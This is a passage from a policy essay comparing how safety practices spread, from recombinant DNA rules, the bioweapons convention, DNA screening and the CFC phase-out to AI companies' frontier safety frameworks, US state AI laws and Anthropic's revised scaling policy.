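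Cambridge, Massachusetts, filled that gap locally. When Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and the city council asked Harvard and its neighbour MIT to stop such work for three months. A panel of residents who did no genetic research spent the next few months questioning scientists. In early 1977 the city adopted the panel's recommendation to allow the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and it applied the rule to companies as well as universities.

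Several other towns, including Amherst and Princeton, passed similar ordinances, and New York and Maryland passed similar state laws. The rule didn't drive the industry out of Cambridge. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened there in the early 1980s, and the area later became one of the industry's main centres worldwide. The universities were probably the main attraction, but a settled rule gave companies some assurance that the city wouldn't suddenly stop their work.

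Governments abroad adopted similar rules within a few years. Britain had begun its own inquiry before Asilomar and set up a national advisory group in 1976, which reviewed experiments case by case. Most of Western Europe and Japan used the American guidelines, the British ones or a mixture. The rules spread faster than almost any policy in Walker's study of American states, for fairly clear reasons. The field was small, its leading scientists knew one another, and many of them had helped to write the recommendations. Public funders paid for most of the work and could withdraw their money.

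The rules also became easier to follow. The NIH began relaxing them in 1979 as experiments continued without accidents, and by the early 1980s most recombinant work needed no special approval. Later adopters therefore copied less strict rules than the first laboratories had accepted. No one has linked a disease outbreak to the kind of experiment that worried Berg's group. That doesn't prove the rules prevented one, because the danger may have been smaller than the group feared.

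### A weapons ban without inspections

The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Governments had already promised to give them up. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, and in November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its own and destroy its stocks. American officials doubted that the weapons had much military value, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The officials also worried that continued American work would help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

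The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. With more than 180 member countries, it is one of the most widely adopted arms control agreements, but it has no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, but it began to expand its weapons programme at about the time it signed. From the early 1970s, an organisation called Biopreparat ran much of the work under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes a system that employed tens of thousands of people. It was probably the largest biological weapons programme any country has had.

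Part of the reason seems to have been that many Soviet officials assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme, and nothing in the convention let either side check. A secret arsenal would also be more useful to the Soviets if their rivals had given up theirs. Unilateral restraint by the United States therefore didn't reassure its main rival, and it may have made cheating more attractive.

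Even a fatal accident didn't expose the programme. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory but couldn't prove it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the anthrax had come from the laboratory. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of it. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line.

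The West learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. By then, a signatory had been breaking the convention on a huge scale for nearly two decades. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violators and expose the secrets of honest companies.

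The convention still has some value. It made biological weapons illegitimate, so governments that want them have to hide the work, which raises the cost and limits training and deployment. It also led most members to pass national laws against them. But the number of members is a poor measure of the convention's coverage.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories now order DNA from companies that make it to specification. A supplier can check whether an order matches the DNA of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In 2009 five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to make both checks. The American government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and updated it in 2023.

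The consortium has said that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. That is high coverage for a voluntary practice, but the estimate is some years old and comes from the consortium itself. Its members' share of suppliers could also be very different from their share of capacity. Some companies outside the consortium screen too, and nobody publishes a full count of those that don't.

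Voluntary screening can put careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because they pay for the checks and sometimes delay honest customers, while a supplier that skips them can be cheaper and faster. Protection depends heavily on the least careful supplier, as with Hirshleifer's dykes. Responsible Care had a similar problem, but DNA suppliers have a stronger motive to be careful, because a single disaster traced to an order could ruin the company that filled it.

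Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. This would have used research funding to influence suppliers, including foreign ones, much as the NIH used grants in 1976. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that would require screening in the EU.

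### From spray cans to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. They are cheap, stable and almost harmless to breathe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift to the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, so its loss would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

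Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or a pump. Oregon passed the first state ban in 1975. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada acted around the same time. The European Community did much less, limiting production capacity and asking for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols, which was already falling.

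After these bans, world production of CFCs dipped, then grew again in the 1980s as companies used more of them in refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronics. But the bans changed what American industry wanted. It had already lost its spray can market, and it feared that Congress would impose further limits at home while European competitors carried on. In 1986 the main industry group and DuPont, the largest producer, announced their support for international limits. German carmakers with catalytic converters had supported stricter European rules for a similar reason.

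In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for the rest.

### Trade limits and payments

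The protocol gave outsiders two reasons to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stop selling to them and importing products such as refrigerators that contained the gases. From 1990 a Multilateral Fund, paid for by rich countries, covered the extra costs that poorer members faced in switching. A country has a financial reason to join when

*sL* > *C* − *P*

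*L* is what a country would lose if it could not trade the affected goods with anyone, *s* is members' share of that trade, *C* is the cost of giving up CFCs and *P* is the payment from the fund. In a hypothetical case, *L* is $100 million and *C* is $60 million. Without a payment, the country joins only if members account for more than 60% of its trade in these goods. A $40 million payment from the fund lowers that threshold to 20%.

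Each country that joins also raises *s* for those still outside, so countries can join faster as membership grows. This is the opposite of a race in which careful actors lose business to careless ones. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this effect made the trade limits central to the treaty's success, and that members rarely had to use them because nearly every country joined.

The payments mattered most to the largest developing countries. China and India had at first stayed out of the protocol, and both planned to make far more refrigerators. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, once the fund existed. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

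Substitutes made all of this affordable. Chemical companies developed replacement gases within a few years, and some users found they didn't need a gas at all. Electronics firms, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Many of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which members agreed in 2016 to phase down. The ozone layer is recovering, and the Antarctic hole should close by about 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment.

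### Catching the CFC-11 cheats

By 2010 reported production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, was close to zero. Old foam and equipment still leaked, but those emissions should have fallen slowly. Scientists can check this from the air, since the amount of gas in the atmosphere changes each year by

change = emissions − amount ÷ lifetime

A molecule of CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere. In round numbers, if the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes, sunlight destroys about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. If it falls by 35,000, emissions must have been 65,000.

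Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. This implied that emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in air circulation could explain part of the slowdown. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that it was in eastern Asia.

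In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues narrowed down the source using monitoring stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. The researchers ran weather models backwards and traced the increase mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest because many parts of the world have no station nearby.

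In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government disputed that this use could explain the full rise in emissions, but it inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some producers.

In a second study, published in 2021, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions then fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, roughly their level before the rise. The cheating had lasted about six years. Because it ended soon after the first report, scientists expected it to delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

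### Why the outcomes differed

The table compares the conditions that each practice faced.

| | Safer substitute | Detection of cheating | Number of producers | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on armed drone sales | None that gave buyers the same ability | Easy for large drones, hard for small ones | Few in 2010, many now | Sales, allies and military advantage |
| Genetic engineering rules in the 1970s | Weakened bacteria | Fairly easy in publicly funded laboratories | A few hundred laboratories, mostly with public funding | Small, and smaller as the rules relaxed |
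| Ban on biological weapons | Other weapons, for rich countries | Very hard | Any government with a capable laboratory | Possible military surprise |
| DNA order screening | Not needed, since honest orders still go through | Hard without testing suppliers | Many, in many countries | Lower costs and faster delivery |
| CFC phase-out | Good ones within a few years | Good in regions with monitoring stations | About twenty large companies at first | Slightly cheaper foam |

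Every condition in the table was favourable for CFCs, so it is hard to say which mattered most, though the other cases help a little. Drone sales were easy to detect, because governments announced many of their purchases and displayed the aircraft in parades, but detection wasn't enough. China and Turkey had broken no binding promise by selling drones, and the missile regime had no trade penalties that could have made them stop. The Soviet Union had made a clear promise, but there was no way to check whether it was keeping it.

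Having few producers helps safe practices spread mainly at the beginning. By the time Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 illegally, the large companies that had dominated the market had long stopped making it, and the violators were small and scattered. Atmospheric measurements still revealed them because they released thousands of tonnes of gas. A laboratory that makes a dangerous organism, or a supplier that ships DNA without checking the order, leaves no such trace in the air.

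## AI safety frameworks, from one company to state law

Outsiders can't easily detect careless AI development. Much of what they know about a company's precautions comes from its frontier safety framework, a published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what safeguards it applies. These policies spread from one company to a dozen in about two years, and lawmakers in three American states and the EU have since built rules around them.

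METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed AI safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks are built on an if-then promise. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company will apply certain safeguards before going further.

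One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applies what it calls ASL-3 protections to models that might cross this threshold. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025.

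A framework should also specify who makes these decisions and what happens if the safeguards aren't ready in time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that companies should commit to pausing development or deployment in that case. Without that commitment, a company can continue even if it lacks the safeguards its own framework calls for.

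### Whether others followed Anthropic

OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By September 2024, another 13 companies had signalled that they would publish one by February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic did, and say many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

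The timing suggests that governments also did a lot to spread the frameworks. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind's framework appeared days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a third summit in February 2025, and four more signed later. Most of the remaining frameworks came out around that deadline. Companies that were simply copying Anthropic would have had no particular reason to publish then.

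Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that didn't sign the Seoul commitments, provide a rough comparison group. They had the same access to Anthropic's policy as anyone else, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither had published a framework, while 12 of the 20 signatories had. This is weak evidence that the summit mattered, because the companies that signed were probably more willing to publish frameworks to begin with.

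Shared wording can be a sign of copying, as it was with the American fair trade laws. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promises to seek outside expert advice on "capability and safeguards assessments", and Anthropic's policy had used nearly the same phrase. But SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the paper by Stelling and colleagues, helped to write G42's framework, so G42 may have got the phrase through SaferAI.

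CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says AI safety rules are similar because the same people and organisations worked on all of them between 2023 and 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a California bill on AI safety and then chaired a working group for the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the EU code and the expert report that led to California's law. Some of the civil society groups involved in both places had the same funders.

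Most likely, Anthropic's example gave other companies a template and showed that a company could operate under it, while the Seoul deadline got most of the later companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic probably influenced the Seoul commitments too, since they called for the same kind of thresholds and safeguards that its policy already had. It is hard to say how much would have happened without Anthropic, because METR's proposal was public and another company could have gone first.

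### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention it and 100% if its commitment is exemplary. The last row of the table shows the score a company would get if it adopted the best of the twelve frameworks' commitments on each criterion.

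| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Finding risks | Measuring risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
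| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods and AI companies only a few years. But a company could score three times the median just by copying commitments that others in the industry have made.

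Some of the areas where the companies scored lowest are basic. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they rely on words like "severe" without defining them. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

Companies were more willing to copy the procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model than to appoint an executive to oversee compliance. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on having such a procedure. Anthropic's policy also created that executive role, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, but eight companies scored zero on having anyone similar.

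Some good ideas came from companies other than the leaders. G42 was the only company with a proper risk committee of managers, and on 16 of the 65 criteria the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider most advanced. They suggest that companies with weaker models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them.

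These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company could score well on a detailed policy it ignored, or badly on a vague one despite having careful staff. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, so it had a stake in that company's score.

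### Chinese developers

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments. None of them had published a framework when Stelling and colleagues checked, and neither had three signatories from elsewhere, including France's Mistral AI.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments from a domestic industry alliance. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The companies' commitments are general and much less specific than a framework, and the laboratory's framework doesn't bind the companies.

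Zhipu, better known abroad as Z.ai, is among the developers whose frameworks are missing. Its downloadable models were only months behind the leaders at hacking.

### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

California first tried a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on the data centres that trained it. AI companies fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design and disclose their own precautions, and the state would gain ways to check.

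The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 drops the shutdown requirement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December. The legislature had passed a more demanding version in June, but the governor and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says New York deliberately matched California's rules so that companies wouldn't face different rules in different states.

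Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds a mandatory independent audit. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three laws look coordinated. The table compares them with the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Given to the EU's AI Office |
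| Outside checks | Company states whether it used any | Company states whether it used any | Compulsory audit | Outside testing, with exceptions |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly through other EU law |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

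The EU code covers more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws, including violations of fundamental rights, but its core is the same. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that the companies' own frameworks already matched much of it. CSIS doubts that the overlap is a Brussels effect, because the rules developed at the same time and influenced one another.

Safety frameworks spread from companies into law, but the laws mostly require what companies had already accepted. An early adopter's practice can thus limit what legislators ask for. California and New York both dropped compulsory outside checks from their bills after industry objected. The model transparency law that Anthropic offered legislators in 2025 was among the least demanding of the nine proposals and rules that CSIS compared.

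The Illinois audit is the biggest addition so far. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests that the audit will do more good if auditors examine what companies' safeguards achieve as well as whether the companies followed their own procedures.

### What the state laws leave out

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Three months later, Anthropic dropped one of its own commitments.

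California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking the company's own framework, which isn't much for a large developer. A company with sales of $5 billion a year takes in about $96 million a week. If delaying a new model by a week to finish its tests cost only 2% of that, the company would lose about $1.9 million, nearly twice the maximum fine. Bad publicity might deter the company more than the fine would.

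The full duties in California and New York apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These thresholds spare small companies a burden, but they also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report on the problem to the legislature, and an earlier version of New York's law would have covered some distilled models, but neither provision became law.

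Public estimates of computing power are also incomplete. CSIS counted only three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The real number is presumably higher, because the count includes no Anthropic models and Anthropic has published a separate framework to comply with the California law.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Legislating too early may lock in the wrong rules, while waiting may leave people exposed, so the law starts by making companies disclose what they know. But Singer and his co-authors acknowledge that California still needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it learns of serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined the state office that receives those incident reports, and two other contributors have joined Anthropic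 and OpenAI.

That defence is reasonable for a first law, but it holds only if officials use the evidence to write a stronger one and the federal government lets them.

### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1, as DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* recounts. House Republicans later gave up on adding a similar one to the annual defence bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, is quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* as saying of the idea that "it keeps coming back".

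The federal push against state AI laws resumed in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states. The task force's first target was a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. State legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. Although the original Colorado law did not address catastrophic risk, its fate could discourage states from passing laws that do.

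After Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the administration began to take the dangers of AI more seriously. It considered requiring companies to submit new models for review before release, but the order it issued in June only invited them to do so.

The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its rules for the most advanced models closely follow those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state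 laws.

A federal law would extend the practice to all fifty states at once. Only three have adopted it so far, all under Democratic control when they acted, which fits the wider pattern of states copying others run by the same party. But a federal law could also freeze the rules at today's level while AI keeps improving, and three years is a long time when leading models come out a few months apart.

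### The pause Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with this promise.

Williams and Freund explain that an escape clause in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader 2024 clause, if a rival without equivalent safeguards reached one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards.

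On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of its earlier promises, including security strong enough to stop most government-backed thieves, became recommendations. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had.

The main reason, given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The race models follow the same logic. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

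In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also assessed how its original plan had worked. It thought the policy had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, and that meeting the ASL-3 standard had proved manageable. It counted the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the laws in California, New York and the EU, as further successes.

Other parts of the plan had failed. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal it could use to persuade companies and governments to act. In practice, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and newer models were out before such studies could finish.

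Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for a company alone. The RAND Corporation had judged that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund add a less flattering reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic would face great expense or a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, so it had an incentive not to declare it. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level needed to do the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic didn't simply escape scrutiny, since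 it had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, but the old threshold was a weak constraint because Anthropic removed it when a model got close.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than firm commitments. The policy still includes three promises that depend on what Anthropic's rivals do.

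| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | What it promises | Whether it will delay its own models |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed the rivals' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
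| A rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these covers the case where a careless rival is close behind. In that case Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause if its own models seemed dangerous, but it doesn't promise one. The promises to delay apply when a delay would hurt Anthropic's competitive position least, either because no rival is close enough to overtake it or because everyone else is being careful too.

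A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the overall pace of progress. Anthropic gives the example of progress that would normally multiply a model's effective training by nine in a year. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9). The July version clarifies that the threshold isn't met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown from other causes, so AI could be doing much of the research without triggering the promises.

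Anthropic has tightened some of the oversight. A trust that helps govern the company can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. But an outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. About once a year, an outside body also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but it doesn't judge whether they worked.

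### Whether voluntary promises failed

Critics of the change argue that Anthropic gained from a promise it didn't keep. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects their evidence. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, recalls its employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic even if it later wanted to back out. When an outsider complained that the policy was unclear about what would make Anthropic pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the outsider evidently hadn't read the policy.

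Some people took jobs at Anthropic or stopped opposing it because of such assurances. The idea of if-then promises also persuaded many who worried about AI that development could safely continue for now. Zvi concludes that the experiment in voluntary restraint is over and that people should treat the new commitments as statements of intent. He also worries that other companies will now find it easier to avoid burdensome precautions.

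Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily take the policy for a binding promise. Another Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, said the company had misjudged how governments and rivals would behave, and that the new policy offers transparency that outsiders can verify. One executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

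Several critics agree that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy. Habryka considers the policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the change at first, but changed their minds because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought it better for the company to say so. They still object that the company is largely "grading its own homework".

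The critics are right about the pause. A promise to stop is valuable because it holds even when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested. The old policy's escape clause doesn't excuse much, because it applied when a rival had reached a threshold without safeguards, while the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to cross one.

Still, some voluntary promises are useful. Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections because of the policy and has kept them, and some other companies have adopted similar filters against biological weapons. A company could bear the burden of these safeguards even if others didn't adopt them. Voluntary promises therefore seem able to spread moderately burdensome precautions, but much less able to make a company give up its place in a race.

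Other companies had begun weakening their frameworks before Anthropic changed its own. xAI's August 2025 framework dropped a commitment, made in the February version, to let outside teams test its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it added little risk compared with rivals' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for many of these revisions, whereas Anthropic explained its own at length. If every company measures its risk against the others, one that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to do the same.

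### Calls for binding rules

If companies can't hold back alone, the remedy is a law that binds them all. In early 2026 Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic wasn't pushing hard enough for one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since pushed much harder. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

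In November, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the companies want rules that serve their own interests. The suspicion is fair, given how closely the state laws follow what the leading companies were already doing. Compulsory testing can also favour large companies, because a small company pays about as much for a test but has fewer sales to cover it.

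The waiting period is harder to explain that way. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a rival the law didn't cover could use a 90-day wait to close much of the gap. A company that only wanted to protect its lead probably wouldn't ask for a waiting period unless it was confident that the rule would also bind its strongest rivals.

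## Ways to protect safe practice as the technology spreads

A national law can't bind a laboratory in another country, or someone who has already downloaded a model. Careful governments and companies can still help their rivals be careful, make the technology harder to get, or use the time before it spreads to prepare for careless users.

### Locks for a rival's bombs

Around 1960 the United States kept many of its nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft with very few American guards. American engineers responded with the permissive action link, a lock that stops a weapon from arming without a code from higher command, so a soldier who seized the weapon couldn't set it off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe.

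An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans too, so American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this case with three later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Between 1961 and 1963 the methods were basic, so sharing the idea was enough for Soviet engineers to design their own locks without seeing an American weapon. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962.

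Later locks were much harder to share. Designers built them deep into the warhead so that a thief couldn't bypass them, and added parts that disable the weapon after several wrong codes. An engineer who helps fit one has to know something about the warhead around it, which is among a government's closest secrets. The receiving country may fear that the device contains a hidden switch the donor could use to disable its weapons. Written instructions also leave out much of what experienced engineers know. Ding argues that complex methods therefore spread only where the two countries' engineers meet regularly, which is how they learn what they can safely discuss and come to trust each other.

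American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together after the Soviet Union collapsed, and from 1994 to 2007 the United States shared complex methods with Russia. It had much less such contact with China and Pakistan and withheld complex devices from both. It gave Pakistan simpler help, such as training for guards.

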